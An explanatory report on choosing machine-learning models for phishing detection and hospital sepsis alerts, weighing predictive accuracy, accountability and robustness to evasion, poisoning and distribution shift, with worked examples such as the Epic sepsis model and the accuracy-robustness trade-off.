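# Predictive performance, accountability and resilience in choosing machine-learning models for security and health

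## What performance, accountability and resilience mean for a prediction model

A prediction model takes recorded facts about a case and returns a label or a forecast, such as that an email is fraudulent or that a patient is likely to become seriously ill. In machine learning, a program derives the rule for making these predictions from past cases with known outcomes, and an organisation then applies it to new ones. Whoever buys or builds such a model wants its predictions to be right (predictive performance), somebody to answer for them (accountability), and the predictions to hold up when an attacker interferes or circumstances change (resilience). People in the field often say that these properties conflict, and that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand and the easiest to attack.

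### Two running cases

Phishing uses a message or web page that imitates a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. A phishing detector examines features of a link or page, such as the length of the address, and decides whether to block it. A malware detector does the same for program files. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained phishing detectors on 10,000 web addresses with 48 features each.

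A missed phishing page can let an attacker steal a password or break into a company's network, but false alarms also do harm. In February 2026, Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online, quarantined legitimate messages for seven and a half days. Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), attributes this to an updated rule for spotting more sophisticated phishing links. The notice does not describe the rule as a learned model, but learned models can fail in the same way. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*, a machine-learning model in the same service flagged messages from Gmail as spam in May 2025.

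The hospital case is a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a US maker of health-record software, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and a revised version in 2022. Version 2 gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A missed case can delay fluids and antibiotics, which improve survival when given early. A false alert takes up a clinician's time, and frequent false alerts lead staff to ignore true ones. At the four health systems in the study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

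### The families of model

Different models can produce the same alert through very different calculations. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A generalized additive model (GAM) works the same way but replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so that risk can be high at both low and high body temperatures. A single decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions with a prediction at the end of each branch. These are the usual candidates for an interpretable model because a person can follow the whole calculation when the model is small, though not when a tree has a thousand branches.

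A tree ensemble combines many trees, often hundreds. In a random forest, each tree learns from a different sample of the data, and the forest combines their outputs by vote or average. In gradient boosting, which the widely used program XGBoost implements, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each layer. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on many tables, often artificial ones. It then makes predictions for a new table by using that table's labelled rows as context, with little or no further training. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it can classify an email or a clinical note from written instructions.

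A typical ensemble or neural network counts as a black box because nobody can follow its whole calculation. A simple model with a secret formula is also a black box. The first Epic model, for example, was a logistic regression, but it was proprietary, and the doctors who received its alerts could not inspect the weights.

### Predictive performance

Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unmanipulated test data. It is easy to understand but badly misleading when the condition of interest is rare. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of the Epic model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 87.6% of the others (its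 specificity). Per 1,000 hospitalizations, the model compares as follows with a rule that never raises an alert.

| Per 1,000 hospitalizations | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alerts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model, version 2 | 20 | 13 | 120 | 87% |
| Never alert | 0 | 33 | 0 | 97% |

The useless rule is ten percentage points more accurate than the model. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so the 967 patients without sepsis count for far more in the total than the 33 who have it. In the table, only about one alert in seven is right, which shows why hospitals complain about alerts even from a model that ranks patients well.

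Researchers create the opposite distortion when they balance their test data. Half of the addresses in Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing set are malicious, and their XGBoost detector classified 98.1% of the test addresses correctly. Real traffic contains far less phishing. If one address in 1,000 were malicious, and the detector made errors at the same rate on both classes, it would raise about 19 false alarms for every true one.

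A common alternative is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on where the hospital sets its threshold or, in principle, on how rare the positives are, but it does depend on what counts as a case. Tuttle and colleagues first took one score per hospitalization, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the entire stay for everyone else, and found an AUC of 0.86. They then checked at each hour of the stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse sees on the ward. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at their four sites, where the hospitals had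 tuned the model to their own patients.

Neither accuracy nor AUC shows whether predicted risks match how often the condition occurs. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk develop the condition. Halving a well-calibrated model's probabilities would make them all too low but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would keep the same ranking. Epic's score is not a probability, and its meaning varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

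### Accountability

Computer scientists have sometimes used "accountability" for a property of the model. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of security and privacy in machine learning, explained the term as giving reasons for particular outputs and treated it as another name for transparency. In political science, accountability is a relation between people or organisations. That sense is more useful to someone choosing a model, because a court can fine a person or an organisation but not a model.

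Much of the recent literature on accountability starts from a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. From this, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw the questions of who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For AI systems, *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) gives developers, manufacturers and deployers as examples of the actor, a court or an auditor as the forum, and fines as a consequence. The obligation to explain can be formal, as under a law or contract, or informal.

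Suppose a patient's sepsis goes unnoticed. Epic built the model, the hospital chose the threshold and perhaps retrained the model on its own records, and someone on the ward may have muted the alerts, so each can blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named this the problem of "many hands" in 1996. Cooper and colleagues adopt the name and add that the party who answers for a harm need not be the one who caused it. An institution may designate whoever has the money to compensate, the knowledge to explain or the authority to change things. The hospital and the vendor should agree on who will answer before any harm occurs, including who answers for the threshold and who for the model itself.

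Microsoft's notice about the quarantined email is a small example of giving an account. Microsoft told customers the cause and the dates, and promised a fuller report within two business days. But those customers may not have been able to impose any consequence. If they could not, accountability was missing on the strict reading in *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, which requires every part of the accountability relation to be present.

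Interpretability, post-hoc explanation, documentation and audit all help a forum scrutinise a model, but none of them obliges anyone to answer to it. An interpretable model lets the forum follow the calculation directly. For a black-box model, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of a prediction. SHAP, the most common such method in security research, divides the prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Documentation records details such as the training data and intended use. An audit lets an outsider examine and challenge the system. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) rates tools for auditing as more central to accountability than tools for explanation.

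Explanations can even make it harder to assign responsibility. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that people may come to see a system that gives reasons as an agent that deserves blame, which takes attention away from its developers. They add that explanations can make patients falsely appear to have control over decisions, and so to share the blame. Studies show that people blame algorithms for harm whether or not the algorithms give explanations, so it is less certain how much explanations add to that blame. Either way, a hospital could be fully answerable for a black box, or use a one-page scoring rule for which nobody is answerable. The choice of model affects accountability indirectly, by making it easier or harder to give an honest account.

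### Resilience, robustness and attack

Resilience means keeping or recovering acceptable performance under attack, faults or changing data. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes in resilience the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully" when full function is impossible. Resilience in this sense is a property of the whole service, including its monitoring, fallback procedures and staff. For example, testing a model alone could not have revealed that Exchange Online would take a week to recover.

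Robustness is the narrower part of resilience that an experimenter can test. It means that predictions stay correct or stable when the input changes in a specified way. NIST uses the word more broadly, for maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, but measuring robustness requires specifying the change. Researchers do this with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. "Black-box" here describes the attacker's knowledge, so a black-box attack on an interpretable model is possible. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the test allows. Robust accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct under that attack and within that limit.

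A robustness figure means very little without these details. Rajhans and Khawarev let an attacker shift every feature of a phishing address by up to 0.3 standard deviations and averaged the accuracy of their XGBoost detector over budgets up to that limit. The average was 98% under one black-box attack and 36% under another. The first attack changes one feature at a time and measures the effect on the score, but a small change rarely crosses a threshold in any of the trees, so these measurements provide almost no information. The second tries random changes and keeps those that help. Even the lower figure needs careful interpretation, because many of these features take only two or three values and some of the shifted inputs don't correspond to any address that could exist.

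The attacks in that study are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input but not the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, describes evasion of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using sophisticated optimisation.

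In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data so that the model learns the wrong rule. For example, someone who can get malicious files labelled as harmless in a shared malware collection could cause a detector trained on that collection to let similar files through. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds it to an input to trigger an error.

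Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can happen without an attacker. Patients may be sicker, a hospital may adopt a new laboratory test, or people may change how they write emails. Tuttle and colleagues report that published tests of the first Epic model in different hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Shift probably explains only part of this range. Wong and colleagues also point to the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor, since a doctor who has ordered antibiotics often already suspects infection.

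Papernot and colleagues connect these failures through an assumption in the standard theory of learning, that training data and later data come from the same source. Most attacks break that assumption on purpose. The remedies still differ, because a hospital can watch for gradual shift and retrain its model, whereas a phishing gang will adapt to a retrained phishing detector.

### Three claims in one

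The common complaint about accurate models combines three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false:

- Accuracy against interpretability: models that a person can follow predict less well than the best black boxes on the same data.
- Accuracy against robustness: models with higher clean accuracy fail more easily under attack, or lose clean accuracy when their makers harden them.
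- Interpretability against robustness: how easily a person can understand a model affects how easily an attacker can defeat it.

The direction of the third claim is disputed. If the most accurate models are both the most opaque and the easiest to attack, more readable models should be safer. Vassilev and colleagues instead list a trade-off between explainability and robustness, in which improving one tends to reduce the other. Evidence for the first two claims cannot settle the dispute, because accurate models could be opaque for one reason and fragile for another.

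Comparisons between real systems seldom test one claim in isolation. Version 2 of the Epic model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, and at Wong and colleagues' four sites it reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old logistic regression. The old model's simplicity may explain part of the gap, but Epic had also corrected flaws in the method, and each site had tuned the new version to its own patients. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it tested several models on the same features. XGBoost reached 96.5% accuracy, and logistic regression, the more readable model, reached 92.7%. The two were equally hard to evade by one measure, the median effort of the easiest successful evasion, which was two units on a scale where the easiest single change takes one.

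## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

In the phishing comparison on shared features, XGBoost was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression, which made about twice as many errors. But logistic regression is one of the least flexible interpretable models, because each feature can only steadily raise or steadily lower the predicted risk. Other interpretable models often recover much of the difference. How much they recover depends largely on whether the features act separately or in combination.

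### What an additive model cannot represent

The more accurate GAMs have terms for pairs of features as well as curves for single ones. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general form:

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the prediction, β₀ is a constant and xᵢ is the value of feature i. The first sum adds one curve fᵢ for each feature. The second adds a surface fᵢⱼ for each pair of features the model uses, which a reader can view as a coloured map. The function g puts the prediction on a scale where contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the log-odds, log(y / (1 − y)). To check a prediction, a person reads one number off each curve and map and adds them.

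The formula has no term for three features acting together. Suppose that a, b and c are yes-or-no features, that all eight combinations are equally common, and that a case is positive when an odd number of the features is present:

| Which of a and b are present | Label if c is absent | Label if c is present |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Negative | Positive |
| Only a | Positive | Negative |
| Only b | Positive | Negative |
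| Both | Negative | Positive |

Every row contains one positive and one negative, so knowing a and b doesn't help predict the label. The same holds for the other two pairs. Each setting of each feature and each pair occurs equally often among the four positive combinations and the four negative ones, so the model's scores for the two groups add up to the same total, whatever the curves look like. No threshold can therefore separate the positives from the negatives. With ordinary training, the model would give every case a risk of 50%.

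Most combinations are easier to model. If a case is positive only when all three features are present, an additive model can give each feature one point and set the threshold at three. It has difficulty when one feature reverses the effect of others. A decision tree, which is also interpretable, can still reproduce the table exactly with eight branches, but that tree is hard to find because the usual algorithms pick one question at a time and no first question improves the prediction here. Black boxes also have difficulty with such rules. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the company Neuralk-AI tested tabular foundation models on a version with eight features, and only three of the models solved it.

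Koike's tests include Bikeshare, a real dataset with strong interactions, where the task is to predict how many bicycles people rent in an hour. The time of day probably matters differently on workdays and at weekends. Koike used the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees, each limited to one feature or one pair of features. Its typical error (root mean squared error, or RMSE) was 99.8 rentals without pairs and 49.4 with them. The better of two black boxes, XGBoost and a neural network, reached 40.6, so the pairwise terms closed about 85% of the gap to that model.

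### Why the gap is often small

Bikeshare was an exception among Koike's six datasets. The EBM with pairs did at least as well as both black boxes on four of the other five and fell behind on one, a set of wine ratings. Koike ran these models at their default settings, and tuning might have helped XGBoost more than the EBM. Still, such near-ties are common on tabular data.

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman described this pattern in 2001 and named it after *Rashomon*, the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. The Rashomon set consists of all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough for a person to read.

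Noise is one reason the set can be large. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. If the features leave 15% of outcomes unpredictable, no model can stay above 85% accuracy, and extra flexibility mostly fits accidents of the training data. Limited test data make models even harder to tell apart. On 1,000 test cases, a model with a true accuracy of 85% will score between about 83% and 87% in 19 tests out of 20. None of this guarantees that a simple model exists. The three-feature table has no noise, and only one rule fits it.

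*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) provides some evidence that ordinary tables contain little complicated structure. Cannistraci and Vogt replaced half the main layers in each of eight black-box models with a single linear step. Across 171 classification datasets, the median loss of AUC was at most 0.002 for every model. When they kept only one layer, six of the models had their largest average loss on a dataset whose label follows a logical rule. The shortened networks are still far too large for anyone to follow, so the experiment supports the premise of the Rashomon argument more than its conclusion.

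The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people who make high-stakes decisions should choose interpretable models over black boxes with explanations attached. Rudin holds that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth for structured data with meaningful features. In one example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest in the US about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts use. Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because analysts who can read a model notice errors in the data and badly chosen features, fix them and train again, which can make the final system more accurate.

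The main reply is that much data does not come as meaningful features. A single pixel has no stable meaning, since an object can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Similarly, the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin's answer for images is a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and shows the matches, though a person cannot follow the calculation that found them.

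Even with tabular data, people have to design the features, such as the 48 that describe each address in the phishing set. A black box that works directly on the page might save that work. A small gap in accuracy can also matter at scale. If a mail service handles a million legitimate messages a day, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.1% prevents 1,000 false alarms daily, although accuracy on those million messages rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

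### Comparing interpretable models with each other

Interpretable models vary widely in predictive performance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 real datasets. Nine methods predicted a number, on 137 datasets, and seven made yes-or-no classifications, on the other 79. Four algorithms appear in both groups. The researchers tuned each method separately for each dataset and limited decision trees to a depth of six so that people could still read them. They scored the number-predicting methods by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. They scored the classification methods by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of positive cases caught.

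The EBM ranked first for predicting numbers, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a neural version of the GAM, and polynomial regression. Linear models, single trees and nearest-neighbour prediction formed the bottom group. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the scores and not just the ranks.

The models showed no such order on classification tasks. The EBM scored slightly higher than the rest and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, scored clearly lower, while the other five had overlapping scores. The team also tried and failed to predict the best model from properties of each dataset, such as its size and class balance. Someone building a malware detector or a sepsis score, both classification tasks, therefore has to train several interpretable models and compare them.

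Simpler trees also took longer to train. A standard decision tree algorithm chooses one split after another, whereas an optimal sparse tree algorithm searches for a small tree that is provably the best of its kind. The optimal algorithm produced much smaller trees with slightly lower scores, and took roughly 100 times as long to train. But each final training run had a limit of five minutes on one processor core, so the extra time would rarely affect the choice of model for an organisation that retrains once a month.

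The study cannot show how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up, because it included no black box for comparison. It also did not test whether people can understand the winning models. Koike doubts that they always can. On data about passengers of the *Titanic*, the EBM's curves for age and fare were jagged, with no trend that a reader could easily see. By default, the program may also use five pairs per feature, so a model of Bikeshare's 13 features can have up to 65 maps as well as 13 curves.

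Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM), published in November 2026, restricts every term to a map of one smooth hill or valley over two features. The version Koike tested most fully has 15 of these maps for a reader to inspect.

| Dataset and measure | EBM without pairs | BAM, 15 maps | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare, RMSE (lower is better) | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| California house prices, RMSE | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
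| Wine ratings, RMSE | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival, AUC (higher is better) | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult income, AUC | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

The restriction lowered AUC by at most 0.017 on the three classification tasks, but performance fell more on Bikeshare and house prices. So there is a trade-off even among interpretable models, since an additive model that a busy expert would actually check can be less accurate than one that a person can follow only in principle.

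### Interpretable models against boosted trees

*TabArena*, a public leaderboard that started in 2025, is more useful for measuring the gap to black boxes. It covers 51 datasets and, as *Position* (2026) describes, scores two-class problems by AUC, problems with more classes by log-loss (a penalty for putting low probability on the right answer), and numerical predictions by RMSE. It combines these results into Elo ratings, as in chess. A model gains points by beating others on individual datasets, and a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000 on this scale (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, *TabAbax*, 2026).

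Elo measures how often a model wins but not by how much. The leaderboard therefore also reports "improvability", the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best model for each dataset. The table gives results from the founding paper, *TabArena* (2025), for versions of each model that combine several tuned configurations. The last column roughly converts improvability into AUC for a dataset on which the best model reaches 0.900.

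| Model | Elo | Improvability | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1446 | 9.1% | 0.890 |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% | 0.883 |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 0.856 |

These ratings imply that XGBoost beats the EBM in about 71% of comparisons, but typically by a small margin. The linear model is much further behind, so the many papers that test only a linear model overstate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model. The EBM figure in the table slightly overstates how well an interpretable model performs, because it comes from a blend of several EBMs, which is harder to read than a single one. A single tuned EBM had an improvability of 15.0%.

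### Whether tabular foundation models have reopened the gap

Since 2025, tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees at the top of this leaderboard. Prior Labs, the company behind the TabPFN series, reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that its September model had an Elo of 1866 and an improvability of 7.0%, against 1352 and 17.1% for tuned and combined XGBoost. On a dataset where the best AUC is 0.900, those improvabilities correspond to AUCs of about 0.892 and 0.879. XGBoost's improvability had nearly doubled since 2025 because the best available models had improved, although its own performance had not declined.

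The TabPFN-3.5 tables include no interpretable model, and Elo ratings from different sets of competitors are not comparable, so the gap can only be estimated. If an EBM still trails XGBoost by as much as it did in 2025, it would now be about 0.02 AUC behind TabPFN-3.5 on such a dataset. This suggests that foundation models have roughly tripled the gap an EBM user faces. New foundation models keep arriving. Neuralk-AI's Seldon, for example, ranked third for classification on the 16 November leaderboard, according to *Seldon TFM family*.

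Studies that used simpler measures found advantages of similar size for earlier foundation models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a TabPFN model averaged 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *TabTune* (2025) reported a typical gain over boosted trees of two to four percentage points of accuracy.

Most of these results come from datasets that were split at random into training and test rows, but hospitals and security teams usually face distribution shift. The TabPFN-3.5 report includes a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which tests models on unseen groups, such as a new hospital, and on later periods. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned conventional neural networks still led on new groups, later periods and large tables. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors for new groups and later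 periods.

Cannistraci and Vogt's October 2026 paper seems at first to show tree-based models performing best on hospital data. It reports AUC for eight clinical datasets, six of which appear here. The task for MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients in Boston, was to predict death.

| Dataset | Records | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.759 |
| MIMIC-III | 26,538 | 0.819 | 0.792 |
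| SUPPORT2 | 9,105 | 0.981 | 0.979 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.885 | 0.901 |

The pattern results from how the experiment was set up. Cannistraci and Vogt wanted to measure how much compression harms foundation models, not to find the best clinical model. They gave TabPFN-3 at most 3,000 labelled rows, while XGBoost could learn from the whole training set, about 18,000 records for MIMIC-III. The limit was their choice, since *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports tests with up to a million rows. Their foundation-model scores on larger datasets were also 0.7 to 2.9 points below those on the public leaderboard. The gap on MIMIC-III is 2.7 points. On the three small datasets, the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The paper therefore gives little evidence about whether tree-based or foundation models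 perform better in hospitals, and it has no interpretable baseline.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) directly compares an interpretable model, the EBM, with alternatives. Target leakage means that the features give away the answer, for instance by recording a consequence of the diagnosis. On one of the study's feature sets, the EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440. The study treated differences below 0.005 as unimportant, a threshold set in advance, and by that standard the EBM was no worse than any alternative. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people. TabICL, a black box, took 19 minutes on a graphics processor and would need the heavier computation again for every new batch.

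The tied models made different predictions for the same individuals. The EBM's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree ensembles, but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. This Rashomon effect matters for accountability because an organisation that picks one of two equally accurate models is also deciding which people it will flag, and it cannot use average accuracy to justify that decision to the person affected.

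Foundation models have widened the accuracy gap on standard benchmarks, but there may be no gap on a particular dataset. An EBM takes minutes to train, so this is quick to check.

### Whether a post-hoc explanation can take its place

If the black box turns out to be clearly better, an organisation might use it and add explanations afterwards. Whether this is justified depends on fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what the black box does. One kind of explanation is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. Its fidelity is often measured as the share of cases in which the two models agree.

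A surrogate can agree with a model in most cases without explaining it. Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, at the threshold discussed earlier, raised an alert in about 140 of every 1,000 hospitalizations, so a surrogate that never raised an alert would agree with it about 86% of the time. Rudin goes further, arguing that an explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere would be an equivalent model, which the organisation could use instead. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the patient or customer who receives it cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

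SHAP avoids part of this problem because its contributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, but they can still fail to reveal the rule. If a black box has learned the three-feature table perfectly, the average prediction is 50% and every positive case gets 100%. Knowing one or two features never changes the expected label, so SHAP divides the 50 points equally and gives each feature about 17. In a negative case, each feature gets about minus 17. The absence of feature a therefore raises the prediction in one case and lowers it in another, and the SHAP values don't show why. Koike found the same problem in SHAP plots of an XGBoost model for the *Titanic* data. Passengers with the same value of a feature had widely different contributions, and the plots did not show which other features were responsible.

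Explanation methods can also disagree when neither contains a mistake and nobody is trying to manipulate them. Suppose a model uses one blood-pressure reading and ignores a second that is always identical. One standard version of SHAP varies the two readings independently when it tests their influence, and gives all the credit to the first. Another keeps them identical and splits the credit equally. The first version describes the model's formula, and the second describes how much information each reading gives about the prediction. A hospital that reports only "the SHAP values" has not said which of these it measured.

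Explanations of tabular foundation models reveal especially little about how the models work. Prior Labs reports computing SHAP values for TabPFN-3 up to 120 times faster than before, but the speedup doesn't bring these explanations any closer to the model's inner workings. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) points out that most interpretability work on tabular models stops at such scores. The study instead traces how TabPFN's answer forms from layer to layer, which may help researchers but doesn't give a nurse a way to check an alert.

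Post-hoc explanations are still useful for finding faults. If a hospital's name or a file's timestamp dominates the SHAP values, the developers should investigate, whichever version of SHAP they used. But these explanations cannot show that a particular decision followed from the stated reasons. An additive model is better for that purpose when it performs about as well, because it calculates each prediction directly from the curves and maps that people inspect.

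An exact calculation can mislead too. If two features always have the same value x, a model that adds x for the first and ignores the second makes the same predictions as one that adds 2x for the first and subtracts x for the second. But in the plots of the model that subtracts x, the second feature appears to protect patients. Real features are rarely identical, but strongly correlated ones cause a milder form of this problem, called concurvity, which Koike lists as an open question for BAM.

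Readers may also assume that a curve shows cause and effect. A plot of the first Epic model would have shown risk rising with antibiotic orders, although antibiotics do not cause sepsis. Analysts can catch some of these problems by refitting the model on different samples of the data and checking whether the curves keep their shape. The antibiotic curve would probably pass that test, and only someone who knows how the ward works would see what is wrong with it.

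## Why training for accuracy can leave a model open to attack

The first Epic model relied on antibiotic orders because training puts weight on whatever predicts the outcome. Ordinary training compares a model's predictions with the known labels and adjusts the model to reduce errors, regardless of why a feature predicts the label or who can change it. The model may therefore rely on thousands of features that are each only weakly correlated with the label. An attacker can reverse the prediction by shifting all of them slightly in the wrong direction.

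### Ten thousand weak features and one strong one

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made this argument precise using an artificial dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still explains the trade-off with a similar example.

Each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

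Suppose that p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A weak feature then averages 0.03 in positive cases and −0.03 in negative ones, but it varies so much that its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of this random variation. The average still has a mean 0.03 on the correct side of zero, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so this classifier is 99.87% accurate, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

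Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. In a positive case, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. Accuracy falls to about 0.13%, although no feature has moved by more than 6% of a standard deviation. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a model that uses only this feature stays at 95% accuracy.

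A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

when the attacker's budget ε is at least 2η. With p at 0.95, the bound is 19δ:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy | 99% | At most 19% |
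| Any classifier with 96% clean accuracy | 96% | At most 76% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No classifier can distinguish an attacked positive case whose strong feature is correct from an ordinary negative case whose strong feature is incorrect, because in both the strong feature is +1 and the weak features average about −0.03. Without an attacker, the strong feature conflicts with the weak ones in about 5% of cases, and a model gains accuracy by following the weak ones. Under attack, the conflict occurs in about 95% of cases, and following the weak features gives the wrong answer. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points.

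More data would not raise that ceiling, because the ceiling follows from the data distribution. Adversarial training changes which classifier training finds. At each step, it searches for the permitted change to an example that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the changed example correctly. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this changes the result for a standard linear classifier, with weak features slightly more informative than those above. Ordinary training gave more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave clean and robust accuracy of p, here 95%.

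### Whether real data contain such features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same effect in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture very slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A person looking at the new training set might see a dog labelled "cat". A new model trained on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in real photographs.

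In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a much more robust model. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that this model was less accurate on natural images, which fits the idea that the missing features had been useful.

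These experiments show that brittle but predictive features exist in real data, though Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can also work in other ways. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that much of the weakness comes from how a neural network stores features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. This would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, since a network with less overlap has room for fewer features. Gorton and Lewis could not control overlap directly in a realistic network, so their evidence there is indirect.

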